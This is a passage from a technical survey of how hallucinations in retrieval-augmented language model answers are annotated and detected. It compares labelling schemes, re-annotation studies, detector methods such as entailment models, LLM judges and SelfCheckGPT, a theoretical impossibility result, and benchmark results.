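The second label, which marks spans involving blank fields, accounts for 209 of GPT-4's 354 marked spans in business overviews and 69 of GPT-3.5's 384. The default rule counts these spans as errors, so the two models look similar. Excluding them leaves GPT-4 with 145 errors and GPT-3.5 with 315.

### FaithBench

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) selected only difficult cases for *FaithBench*. Most of the team worked at Vectara, which makes the HHEM detector, and they started from the summaries on Vectara's public leaderboard. They ran five detectors, including HHEM and two GPT models used as judges, and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten models' summaries. They then removed noisy and self-contradictory passages, along with many about European sports whose terms the annotators didn't know. This left 75 passages and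 750 summaries.

Selecting examples on which the five detectors disagreed was meant to keep people from wasting time on obvious errors, which detectors catch anyway. But it also leaves out most errors that all five miss, which are arguably the most dangerous. The hallucination rates apply only to the passages used, some of which were written to trick models, for example by putting two unrelated people with similar names side by side.

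Eleven annotators, about half of them graduate students and the rest machine learning engineers, marked spans and chose among three labels:

- *Unwanted* is a clear hallucination that a reader would not accept. It is "intrinsic" if the passage contradicts it, and "extrinsic" if the passage doesn't support it and it isn't factual either.
- *Benign* is a clear hallucination that world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports, so that a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome. If the passage mentions President Biden and the summary calls him Joe Biden, the first name is benign.
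- *Questionable* covers cases where the answer depends on whom one asks. One example is a train that was 2 hours 45 minutes late in the passage and "almost 3 hours" late in the summary.

A summary takes the worst label of any span in it, with Unwanted the worst, then Questionable, then Benign.

Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.749 when they considered only consistent and Unwanted summaries. It fell to 0.582 when they treated Questionable as a separate class and counted Benign as consistent. Both figures come from after a second round, in which the annotators discussed their differences and agreement rose considerably. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. RAGTruth's 91.8% is the raw percentage agreement between annotators who worked independently on mostly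 easier cases, so the two collections' figures don't show whose annotators were more careful.

### True but not in the source

Annotators can agree on what a page contains and still disagree about what background knowledge a reader may use to interpret it. Ding and colleagues give the example of an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary that credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. An annotator who knows that the Masters winner gets a green jacket will see a paraphrase, while one who doesn't will find no mention of six Masters wins. Guidelines commonly use an ordinary reader as the standard without specifying what that reader knows.

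FaithBench's published examples have the same problem. One summary calls *Finding Dory* a film, which its source never states outright, and the annotators labelled this Benign. Another source reports 77,984 confirmed cases as of 22 February 2020, "including in all provinces of China", and its summary adds that these were cases of a disease. The annotators labelled this addition Unwanted, although most readers would infer "disease" about as easily as "film".

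Ding and colleagues try to settle such cases in their collection, VeriGray, by giving outside knowledge its own category. In their notation, D is the source document, E is world knowledge, s is the sentence to label, and ⊨ means "logically implies".

- *Contradicting*: D ⊨ ¬s. The document implies that the sentence is false.
- *Out-Dependent*: D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s. The document does not imply the sentence, but the document and outside knowledge together do.
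- *Fabricated*: D implies neither s nor ¬s, and D ∪ E ⊭ s. Even outside knowledge does not rescue the sentence.

Sentences that the document supports are *Explicitly-Supported* if they paraphrase it and *Implicitly-Supported* if a reader has to draw the conclusion. Sentences that would get different labels on different readings are *Ambiguous*. The two annotators could label a sentence Out-Dependent only if they cited a reliable web page that confirmed it. This makes their decisions easy to check, but it also means that a true detail nobody has published is labelled Fabricated.

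On average across the models, about 9% of the 2,044 sentences were Out-Dependent, so the rule for such sentences matters a lot. In RAGTruth's question answering task, annotators gave 846 spans the *implicit_true* label. Accepting these spans would lower the share of answers counted as hallucinated from 29.1%, but not below 14.8%, because an answer stops counting only if all its marked spans have that label. FaithBench's results show how different rules affect a ranking of models.

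| Summaries counted as hallucinated (of 75 per model) | Unwanted only | Unwanted and Questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% | 64.0% | 69.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet does better than Gemini 1.5 Flash if only Unwanted errors count, but much worse if Benign ones count too. The order of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo also reverses. With 75 summaries per model, some differences amount to only a few summaries, but Claude's large share of Benign additions is hard to attribute to chance.

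Niu and colleagues count true statements that aren't in the source as errors because models often get detailed facts wrong and their knowledge goes out of date. The argument against this rule is that readers value some of these additions, and that some, such as the president's first name, are harmless. Both arguments seem right for different uses. The rule suits answers with citations, but in casual summaries it will flag many harmless details. Researchers can report scores both with and without the rule only if a collection labels true additions separately from other errors.

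### The schemes side by side

The table below applies the three schemes to the earlier example, in which a page states that a trial enrolled 412 patients, of whom 38 withdrew.

| Answer | Relation to the page | RAGTruth | FaithBench | VeriGray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "9.2% of patients withdrew" | Supported, by calculation | No error | Consistent, or Questionable because of the rounding | Implicitly-Supported |
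| "48 patients withdrew" | Contradiction | Evident conflict | Unwanted (intrinsic) | Contradicting |
| "412 Spanish patients", if they were Spanish | Unsupported addition | Evident baseless information, with *implicit_true* | Benign, if the reader finds it acceptable | Out-Dependent, if a web page confirms it |
| "412 Spanish patients", if they were French | Unsupported addition | Evident baseless information | Unwanted (extrinsic) | Fabricated |
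| "38 patients withdrew", citing a page that doesn't exist | Supported | No error | Consistent | Explicitly-Supported |

In FaithBench and VeriGray, the label for "Spanish" depends on where the patients were really from. These collections are about faithfulness, but their annotators need some knowledge of the world to choose between the labels. RAGTruth separates faithfulness from truth. Its error type depends only on the source, and an extra label records whether the statement may be true.

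All three schemes pass the answer with the invented citation, since none has a label for a bad link.

FaithBench's labels are also ambiguous when the source is wrong. If a passage claims that water has a smell and the summary calls water odorless, the summary contradicts the passage, which suggests Unwanted, but world knowledge supports it, which suggests Benign. Ding and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the document and outside knowledge never conflict, but that assumption doesn't reliably hold for retrieved web pages.

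### Errors that fit badly

Suppose the page had attributed the 38 withdrawals to a preliminary count, and the answer was "38 patients withdrew". Every word of the answer is on the page, but the qualification is missing, so an annotator who has to highlight the wrong words has no obvious ones to choose. Strictly, this is an unsupported addition, since the page doesn't establish a final number. Bao and colleagues list a similar change, from "The Earth was believed flat" to "The Earth was flat", as Unwanted, without classifying it as intrinsic or extrinsic.

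None of the three schemes covers larger omissions. An answer might report that a drug worked but leave out that a tenth of the patients stopped taking it because of side effects. The answer would pass because each sentence is supported, even if a doctor would call it misleading.

Models also merge separate facts. One FaithBench passage mentions the song "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure, and then the album *Hourglass* by James Taylor. GPT-4o put the song on the album. Both the song and the album are in the passage, but GPT-4o invented the link between them, so the error is an unsupported addition. In RAGTruth, a passage recommends 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy for a 3D ultrasound and 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures. A model combined the two into 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures", and the annotators labelled this an evident conflict.

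Wrong inferences can fall under almost any label. FaithBench labels the inference from "penguins cannot fly" to "no birds can fly" as Unwanted. It labels the inference from a university's enrolment figures to "a diverse student body" as Benign, although the figures (23% minority students, and international students from 90 countries) could support an argument for or against that description.

Attributing a fact to the wrong person usually contradicts the source. In one VeriGray example, the article describes José Aldo's eighth title defence, against Conor McGregor, but the summary attributes the defence to McGregor. Attribution to the wrong document is harder to catch. RAGTruth's annotators checked each answer against its three passages together, so an answer that took a number from the third passage but credited the first could pass. Finding that error requires checking each citation separately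 against the passage it names.

### How many labels changed on a second reading

Two annotators can agree closely and still miss errors, because they also agree when both overlook the same phrase. Later readers have found a great many errors that RAGTruth's annotators didn't mark.

The first re-annotation, Blue Guardrails' RAGTruth++ (also written *ragtruth-plus-plus*), covers 408 answers from the question answering and summarization tasks. Two annotators reviewed them independently, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts and then re-annotates nearly all of RAGTruth's test set, including the business overviews.

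A language model judged each of the 2,675 answers and flagged 1,546 (58%) where it disagreed with the original labels. Two of the researchers reviewed every flagged answer and discussed their differences. The team left the other 1,129 unchanged after a random check of 70 found more than 98% correct. The new labels show at least one error in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked none. The revised set has 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers and 3.1 times as many hallucinated spans. If few answers changed from hallucinated to error-free, the share of hallucinated answers rose from roughly 37% to 62%.

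Yu, Zhang and colleagues sorted the 3,540 new spans by type of error. The largest group (39%) was unsupported generalization. For example, a source described one country as the easiest place from which to enter another, and the answer called it a "common route" for people going to the second country to join a terrorist group. Another 25% were mistakes of number or logic, such as "100 passengers and 5 crew" for a total of 100 people, five of them crew. In 18%, the model stated an inference as fact, such as by turning cautious legal analysis into a settled conclusion. In 8%, the model's prior knowledge probably interfered, as when a plaintiff named "Joe Doe" in the source became "John Doe" in the answer.

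The passenger count is a clear mistake that the first annotators missed. The "common route" case is closer to a difference in strictness, and some of the increase must come from reviewers being stricter rather than better at finding errors. The method may also raise the numbers, because reviewers who start from a possible error flagged by a model may be more likely to see one. It can also miss errors, because answers that neither the original annotators nor the model flagged were not rechecked.

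These results affect the HaluBench scores in the previous section, which use RAGTruth's original labels. Some of the 147 answers that o4-mini appeared to flag wrongly probably contain an error, so its real false-alarm rate may be lower.

Seo and colleagues found mistakes mostly in the opposite direction, with annotators more often labelling a supported statement as unsupported than the reverse. From their 14 collections, they assembled 1,749 statements, about half of them labelled supported. Four language models judged every statement. If at least one disagreed with the human label, and three further LLM judges found its reasoning sound, two of the researchers examined the case. Of the 344 cases they examined, they concluded that 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous, together about 16% of all the statements. In the other 68, the model was wrong. After they corrected the labels and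 removed the ambiguous statements, the number of supported statements rose by more than 20, while the number of unsupported ones fell from about 870 to 693.

Only 7 of the 100 RAGTruth statements in that sample were ambiguous. The unit of labelling probably explains much of the difference from the re-annotations. Seo and colleagues judged single statements after removing vague ones, whereas Yu, Zhang and colleagues judged whole answers, where one overlooked phrase is enough to change the verdict. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their 16% to the full collections, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples.

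The main cause of ambiguity in 38% of the 159 cases was that the document was incomplete or indirect, for example because it gave only part of a person's name. In another 30%, the wording had more than one reasonable meaning. Outside knowledge was the main cause in only a fifth. The two researchers who read 344 cases initially agreed only 52.4% of the time.

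## How automated detectors reach a verdict

Having two people read every answer is too slow for an assistant in daily use, so developers use automated detectors. Some detectors compare the answer with the retrieved text. Others compare it with further answers from the same model, or use numbers the model computed while writing it. Only the first method directly tests whether the retrieved text supports the answer.

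### Comparing a passage with a sentence

Many detectors build on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. A detector uses the retrieved passage as the first text and the assistant's answer, or one sentence of it, as the second.

An early version of Vectara's small detector HHEM, *hallucination_evaluation_model*, takes a source and a statement and outputs a number from 0 to 1. According to its model card, a score below 0.5 indicates a likely hallucination. If the source is "A person on a horse jumps over a broken down airplane", the statement that a person is outdoors on a horse scores 0.996, and the statement that a person is ordering an omelette at a diner scores 0.0005. The program also distinguishes who did what. If the source is "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny", the statement "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg"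 scores about 0.003. In a harder pair, the source has a man buying a drink in a bar, and the statement has a "bloke" who "swigs alcohol at a pub". The statement passes with 0.61, although the source doesn't mention alcohol or establish that the man drank anything.

The early HHEM could process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the source and statement combined. Later versions accept longer inputs and still need little computing power. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports a time of under 1.5 seconds for about 2,000 tokens on an ordinary processor. The name HHEM now covers several programs. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* distinguishes the free HHEM-2.1-Open from the commercial HHEM-2.3.

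*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how AlignScore, another entailment model, handles long sources. The model splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences, then scores every sentence against every chunk. It keeps each sentence's highest score and averages these over the answer. The average can hide an error, since an answer with nine sentences scoring 0.95 and one scoring 0.05 still gets 0.86.

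*MiniCheck* judges each sentence separately and passes it if at least one document supports it. This assumes that no sentence needs support from two documents combined and that every sentence makes sense on its own. The first assumption fails when a sentence takes the number of patients from one page and the number of withdrawals from another, and the second when a sentence begins with "it".

MiniCheck was trained partly on constructed errors, but its developers mostly created them by altering the evidence instead of the answer. In one of their two methods, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim, which supported the fact only when combined, and then wrote a document containing all of these sentences. Leaving out one sentence of a pair gave a document that no longer supported the claim. The same claim could therefore appear with either label, so its label could not be guessed from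 its length or wording, which often reveal the label in HaluEval.

### Splitting an answer into claims

One sentence can contain several facts, so some detectors break it up before checking it. RAGAS, which Es, James and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Ragas*, does this with two prompts. The first asks a language model to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. The second gives the model the context and the list of statements, and asks for a brief explanation and a yes or no for each. The faithfulness score is

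F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| the number that the model judged supported. If three of an answer's four statements pass, F is 0.75. *ragR* (2026), a toolkit for the programming language R, still uses a metric of this kind.

The score depends on how finely the model splits the answer. Suppose an answer says "The trial enrolled 412 Spanish patients" and the page gives the number of patients but not their nationality. The answer scores 0 if the model treats it as one statement, and 0.5 if the model splits it into "The trial enrolled 412 patients" and "The patients were Spanish". The rule Patronus used for HaluBench flags scores below 0.5, so the answer fails only if it isn't split. An assistant can also raise its score without fixing any error by adding more statements that the page supports.

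Splitting a response into facts takes many comparisons if the detector checks each fact separately. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 facts each. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography. RAGAS makes fewer model calls by checking all the statements in one prompt.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues re-annotated RAGTruth to test RT4CHART, a more thorough claim checker. A language model first splits the answer into claims without seeing the context, so that the context can't influence the wording. The model must keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". The program then cuts the context into windows of 25 sentences, each sharing 10 with the next. An LLM judge labels every claim against every window as entailed, contradicted or not in the context. At first, a claim counts as contradicted if any window contradicts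 it, and otherwise as entailed if any window supports it. Finally, the judge checks each claim against the full context and can change its label.

Their example shows why the last step is needed. A company's policy limits an extension to its free-trial plan, restricts eligibility to new users who verify their identity, and sets the extension at seven days, each in a different sentence. The claim that verified new users can get a seven-day extension of the free trial depends on all three sentences. No two-sentence window contains all the evidence, so the claim is labelled as missing from the context until the judge reads the whole policy.

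RT4CHART shows the evidence behind each label and flags an answer if any claim fails. It needs many model calls. A context of 100 sentences makes six windows, so an answer with 20 claims needs 120 local judgements and 20 rereadings of the full context, in addition to splitting the answer into claims.

### LLM judges and span markers

The simplest detector to set up is an LLM judge, a general model that receives the context, the answer and instructions. Es and colleagues used one as a baseline for RAGAS, giving ChatGPT a definition of faithfulness and asking for a score from 0 to 10. The second step of RAGAS is also an LLM judge, and Lynx is a judge with extra training. Judges can do arithmetic and explain their verdicts, but those verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt. Information from a judge's training may also affect its verdict, even when the prompt tells it to use only the context.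 Yu, Zhang and colleagues add that a judge can miss subtle contradictions when it reads a long context all at once.

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, trained a much smaller model to mark the hallucinated words in an answer. The model takes the context, question and answer as one text of up to 4,096 tokens, enough for the longest example in RAGTruth (2,632 tokens), and gives each token of the answer a probability of being hallucinated. Neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 form a marked span. The two versions have 150 million and 396 million parameters, and Kovács and Recski report that they process about 30 to 60 examples per second on a single graphics processor.

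LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, which count every unmarked word as supported. Later readers found many errors that the first annotators had missed, so training must have taught the model to accept some errors it should flag. LettuceDetect also doesn't show which part of the source conflicts with a flagged span. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extended the method to Danish and Icelandic by having a language model write wrong answers with the hallucinated tokens labelled, so those versions depend on constructed errors.

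### Agreement between repeated answers

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) designed *SelfCheckGPT* for cases where there is no source to consult and the model returns only text. After the model answers a question, they ask it the same question 20 more times, with some randomness in its choice of words. In one version, a language model checks each sentence of the original answer against each new answer. The sentence gets 0 points if the new answer supports it, 1 if it doesn't and 0.5 if the checking model's reply is unclear, and the average is its hallucination score. Another version uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that each new answer contradicts the sentence, then averages those probabilities. Either version requires 200 comparisons for a ten-sentence answer.

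The method relies on the idea that a model gives consistent answers about things it has learned well. Manakul and colleagues give the example of "Lionel Messi is a", which a model will almost always continue with "footballer". After "John Smith is a", no profession is much more likely than the rest, so repeated answers will differ.

Comparing an answer with 20 new ones from the same model measures the model's confidence, which is different from whether the source supports the answer. When the assistant has retrieved a page, all 21 answers draw on that page and can share the same misreading. If a badly laid-out table leads the model to read 38 withdrawals as 48 every time, the 20 new answers will all support the error, and its hallucination score will be 0. A correct sentence can also be flagged. If the original answer correctly gives 38 withdrawals but only three of the new answers mention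 withdrawals, the other 17 don't support the sentence, so it scores 0.85 and looks like a hallucination. A browsing agent may also open different pages on each run, so its answers can disagree even if each is faithful to its own sources.

### The trial answers in four detectors

Suppose the page that reports 412 patients and 38 withdrawals also mentions that a follow-up trial began in 2024 but gives no figures for it. The table lists the predicted responses of four detectors to four answers, based on how each method works.

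| Answer | Correct verdict | Small entailment model, sentence by sentence | RAGAS | LLM judge | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "9.2% of patients withdrew" | Supported | May flag it, because it can't divide | Passes it if the model does the division | Passes it if the judge does the division | Passes it if the other answers give or imply the same figure |
| "A follow-up trial began in 2024. 38 patients withdrew from it." | Second sentence unsupported | May pass it, because "it" has lost its meaning | May pass it if the split leaves "38 patients withdrew" | Should flag it | Depends on whether the mix-up recurs |
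| "The trial enrolled 412 Spanish patients", which is true | Unsupported addition | Should flag it | 0 or 0.5, depending on the split | May pass it if the judge knows the trial | Passes it if the model adds "Spanish" every time |
| "48 patients withdrew", an error the model always makes | Contradiction | Should flag it | Should flag it | Should flag it | Passes it |

The error about the follow-up trial is hard to detect because the number does appear on the page, but the answer attributes it to the wrong trial. Yu, Zhang and colleagues require every claim to be understandable on its own, so the second sentence would become "38 patients withdrew from the follow-up trial". But their model splits each sentence into claims without using the previous sentence, which contains the noun that "it" refers to.

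Simple number matching fails on a percentage calculated from the evidence. In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) check names and numbers individually. One of their measures divides the count of numbers shared by the answer and the evidence by the count of all distinct numbers in either. If the evidence contains 412 and 38, an answer containing only 38 scores one half, but the wrong number 48 scores 0, and so does 9.2, the correct percentage for 38 out of 412. They combine this measure with others and use the result to train a model that gives the final verdict, so the effect on that verdict may be smaller.

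Jia and colleagues also remove the strongest evidence and check whether the claim still has support, because a chance word match tends to disappear under small changes. This makes sense for a claim that several passages confirm. But the number of withdrawals appears in only one sentence, so a correct answer that relies on it could be mistaken for a chance match.

### Signals from inside the model

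A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier in the text, while feed-forward networks add information that the model stored during training. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) measures both contributions as the model writes.

For the context, they take the 10% of retrieved tokens that an attention head weighted most heavily and average the model's internal representations of them. They then measure how similar this average is to the representation of the new token. For stored knowledge, they work out which next words the model favours just before and just after a feed-forward network, and measure how much the network changed them. The hallucination score is a weighted sum of the knowledge scores minus a weighted sum of the context scores:

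H = Σ αP − Σ βE

Here P is the knowledge score of a feed-forward network, E is the context score of an attention head, and α and β are weights set using labelled answers. The sums cover only the heads and networks that Sun and colleagues linked to hallucination. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores in faithful answers than in hallucinated ones.

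These scores reflect where an answer came from, so they may be high for a supported answer written from memory and low for a misreading of the page.

ReDeEP needs the model's attention weights and internal states. A company can read these in its own model, but someone testing a closed product from outside usually gets only the text. An outside tester could run the finished answer through an open model and use that model's internal states instead. Manakul and colleagues tried a similar substitution with word probabilities. But this measures how the open model processes the answer, which may be quite different from how the closed product wrote it.

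Word probabilities are also the basis of FRANQ, a method from Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It estimates whether a claim is true, and treats faithfulness as a step along the way:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true if unfaithful)

FRANQ uses AlignScore to estimate the probability that the claim is faithful. For long answers, it bases the other two estimates on the probability that the model assigns to the claim's words. It computes this probability with the retrieved passages for the faithful case and without them for the unfaithful case, where the claim presumably came from the model's memory. It then uses labelled claims to bring the raw numbers closer to real probabilities.

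To use invented numbers, AlignScore might give a 0.1 probability that the page supports the claim that the patients were Spanish. The adjusted probability that the claim is true might be 0.9 if it is faithful to the page and 0.7 if it is not. FRANQ would then score the claim 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72, or probably true. This fits the definition used by Fadeeva and colleagues, who don't count a true addition as a hallucination, but a high score doesn't mean that the claim is faithful.

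Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, also removes the passages, but to test faithfulness. An open model reads a finished answer twice, once with the retrieved text and once without it, and computes the probability of every token. The score for a sentence is the average, over its tokens, of

log p(token, with context) − log p(token, without context)

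If "38" has a probability of 0.8 with the page and 0.01 without it, its difference in log probability is about 4.4. If "Spanish" has a probability of 0.02 both times, its difference is 0. The detector flags sentences with a low average difference, assuming they don't depend on the retrieved text. Removing one passage at a time also shows which passage a sentence depends on most, so a reviewer knows where to start reading. For five passages, the whole procedure takes seven readings.

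The method doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer, so it can check a closed product if the tester has the passages. With a 1.5-billion-parameter scoring model, two readings take about 1/47 as much computation as the LLM judge Bouke compared it with. The method works least well on short factual questions, because the scoring model may already know the answer, and then the passages make little difference.

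Averaging can also hide unsupported details. In "The trial enrolled 412 Spanish patients", the large difference for "412" can outweigh the zero difference for "Spanish". Similarly, "48 patients withdrew" may look well grounded because all but one digit comes from the page.

### When detection is possible in theory

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a detector can learn to recognize hallucinations at all. They use "hallucination" to mean a false statement, so their result is about factuality.

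The formal model starts with a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. One of them is the real world, K, but the detector isn't told which. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement appears eventually. After each one, it can check whether the language model would produce certain statements. It then guesses whether G, the set of everything the language model would produce, contains anything false. The detector succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its guesses are right. This setup assumes that the detector has unlimited computing power, that the examples contain no mistakes, and that there are no prompts.

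Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can succeed exactly when a learner could identify, from true statements alone, which world in a collection of possible worlds is the real one. Dana Angluin had already shown that very few collections allow this.

True statements never rule out a world in which those statements and others are true. A case in the style of E. Mark Gold, who introduced the problem in 1967, shows how this makes a detector fail. A language model produces every statement on an endless list. In one possible world all of them are true, and for every finite selection there is a world in which only those are true. An adversary shows the detector one true statement over and over. The detector must eventually declare that the model hallucinates, since this may be the only true statement. The adversary then adds a second statement and repeats both until the detector declares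 a hallucination again, then adds a third, and so on. If this continues forever, every statement on the list is true, so the model never hallucinated and the detector was wrong infinitely often.

The paper's example is mistaken, although this doesn't affect the theorem. It uses numbers as statements and has one world for the multiples of each whole number. The paper concludes that detection is impossible there, but the smallest number in each world identifies it, such as 2 for the even numbers. That number must appear eventually, so a detector that always chooses the world based on the smallest number seen so far will find the right one.

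Labelled errors remove the difficulty. Suppose the detector sees every statement, true or false, with a correct label. For each false statement, it checks whether the language model would produce it, and if so, permanently reports a hallucination. If the model produces any false statements, the detector will reach one after a finite number of steps; otherwise, it never reports a hallucination. This works for any collection of worlds that can be put in a list. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes a similar strategy for Gold's problem, which is to assume the infinite world until a false statement rules it out.

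Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on expert-labelled errors. The support is loose, because the proof needs a correct label for every possible statement. They leave open how many labelled errors are enough and whether noisy labels would work, and collections such as RAGTruth are finite and noisy.

Checking an answer against a given text is easier than the task in the theorem, where the detector has to work out what is true and then judge everything a model could ever produce. A retrieval detector is given the context and judges one answer. In the theorem's terms, it already knows K and has to look up a few statements, which the formal model allows freely. In practice, the hard part is deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage, which the theorem assumes is already solved. Karbasi and colleagues argue that their negative result should carry over to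 real systems because their model is simpler than reality. That is reasonable for a detector that must learn the truth from examples, but a detector with the source text has information that theirs lacks.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues more broadly that every model on any list gives wrong answers to infinitely many questions, and that a second model checking the first has the same limit. This rules out a perfect detector but not a very good one, because infinitely many errors can still be rare. There are infinitely many multiples of a million, for example, but they make up only one in every million whole numbers.

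## Tests of detectors against human labels

A proof that no detector can be perfect doesn't show how good the existing ones are. Researchers measure this by running detectors on answers that people have already labelled and counting how often the verdicts match. Few early collections of labelled answers had long source texts, which are slow for people to read. Chen and colleagues, from Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, built TRIVIA+ to fill that gap.

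### TRIVIA+

The questions and reference texts come from five existing datasets, which cover trivia, web searches, Wikipedia, medical articles and paragraphs with questions that require counting. A large commercial model from 2024, which the team could not name for legal reasons, answered the questions first. The team kept only the questions where the model's answer shared very few words with the dataset's correct answer. They expected these answers to contain more errors, so annotators would spend less time on error-free ones. Two smaller open models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, then answered the kept questions.

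The collection has 3,224 answers, of which 1,123 (35%) are hallucinated. Because of the filter, that share doesn't estimate how often the models hallucinate. All the errors occurred naturally. The median context has 2,800 characters and the longest has 94,000.

Eighteen annotators labelled every sentence of each answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. A supplementary sentence makes no claim about the question, such as a remark that the answer reflects the model's understanding of the article. An answer counts as hallucinated if it has at least one contradicted or unmentioned sentence. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was correct about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were correct 89% of the time.

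The team collected several votes per answer. In the first round, two people labelled each sentence, two more joined if they disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. The team then removed several weak annotators and had three people label each of the remaining answers, about two-thirds of the total. On answers with three independent votes, agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

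The guidelines told annotators to ignore wrong reference numbers because users would not see them. An answer therefore passes even if it takes a fact from one article and cites another, which can also happen in RAGTruth.

Chen and colleagues tested several kinds of detector on TRIVIA+ and on older collections. Their LLM judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had to reason before giving a verdict. A "few-shot" version also received three examples that the judge had got wrong. They ran SelfCheckGPT with three new answers for comparison instead of the original 20. The trained detector was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, trained separately on each collection. The table gives F1, with hallucinated answers as the positive class.

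| Detector | HaluEval (constructed errors) | RAGTruth, question answering | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Few-shot LLM judge | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.692 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |
| Flagging every answer | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

The last row follows from the share of hallucinated answers in each test set, about 50%, 18% and 35%. These shares affect F1, but they explain very little of the trained detector's drop in F1. The detector made about one mistake per 250 HaluEval answers, and with the same error rates its F1 would be above 0.99 even if only 18% of answers were hallucinated.

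On TRIVIA+, the plain judge caught 82% of the hallucinated answers, and 40% of its flags were wrong. Its accuracy was 75%, compared with 65% for a program that passes every answer. A detector trained on thousands of labelled answers did no better than a prompted general model. The trained detector and SelfCheckGPT had an advantage because the team chose their cut-off scores to maximize F1 on the test set.

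### Scoring detectors against machine-made labels

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers have a language model label the test answers. To measure how this affects detector scores, Chen and colleagues had a language model label the TRIVIA+ answers, then scored the detectors against both its labels and the human ones. The model's labels matched the human labels 74.9% of the time.

| Detector | F1, machine labels | F1, human labels | Accuracy, machine labels | Accuracy, human labels |
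|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot LLM judge | 0.929 | 0.692 | 93.0% | 73.8% |
| LLM judge with an automatically improved prompt | 0.912 | 0.670 | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.763 | 0.675 | 74.7% | 75.7% |
| Trained Mistral 7B | 0.708 | 0.663 | 68.5% | 72.7% |

The few-shot judge scores nearly perfectly against the machine labels because it is almost the same program that made them. The labels seem to come from the plain judge, whose accuracy against human labels is also 74.9%, and the few-shot judge is the plain judge with three examples added to its prompt. When the plain judge mislabels a passage, the few-shot judge usually makes the same mistake, which counts as correct when scored against the machine labels.

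F1 rises for all four detectors when machine labels replace the human ones, partly because the plain judge marks about 47% of the answers as hallucinated, compared with 35% for humans. Accuracy rises only for the two variants of the plain judge. A researcher with only the machine labels would rate the few-shot judge far above SelfCheckGPT, although the two do about equally well against the human labels.

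Machine labels are less of a problem in training. Measured against human labels, the detector's F1 was 0.643 when trained on machine labels and 0.663 when trained on human ones.

### Results across four collections

A single collection may favour one kind of detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on human-labelled summaries from four collections: AggreFact, with summaries from systems older than ChatGPT; TofuEval, with summaries of meetings; the news summaries in RAGTruth; and FaithBench. The figures are balanced accuracies in percent.

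| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| MiniCheck 7B, whole summary | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini, with a prompt from Google's FACTS leaderboard | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |

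GPT-4o had the highest average of the detectors tested, at 77.4%, and o3-mini had the highest score on FaithBench, at 68.8%. The small MiniCheck model came within six points of GPT-4o on the first three collections but did little better than guessing on FaithBench. HHEM scored below 68% on RAGTruth, even though Vectara built it using RAGTruth's training examples.

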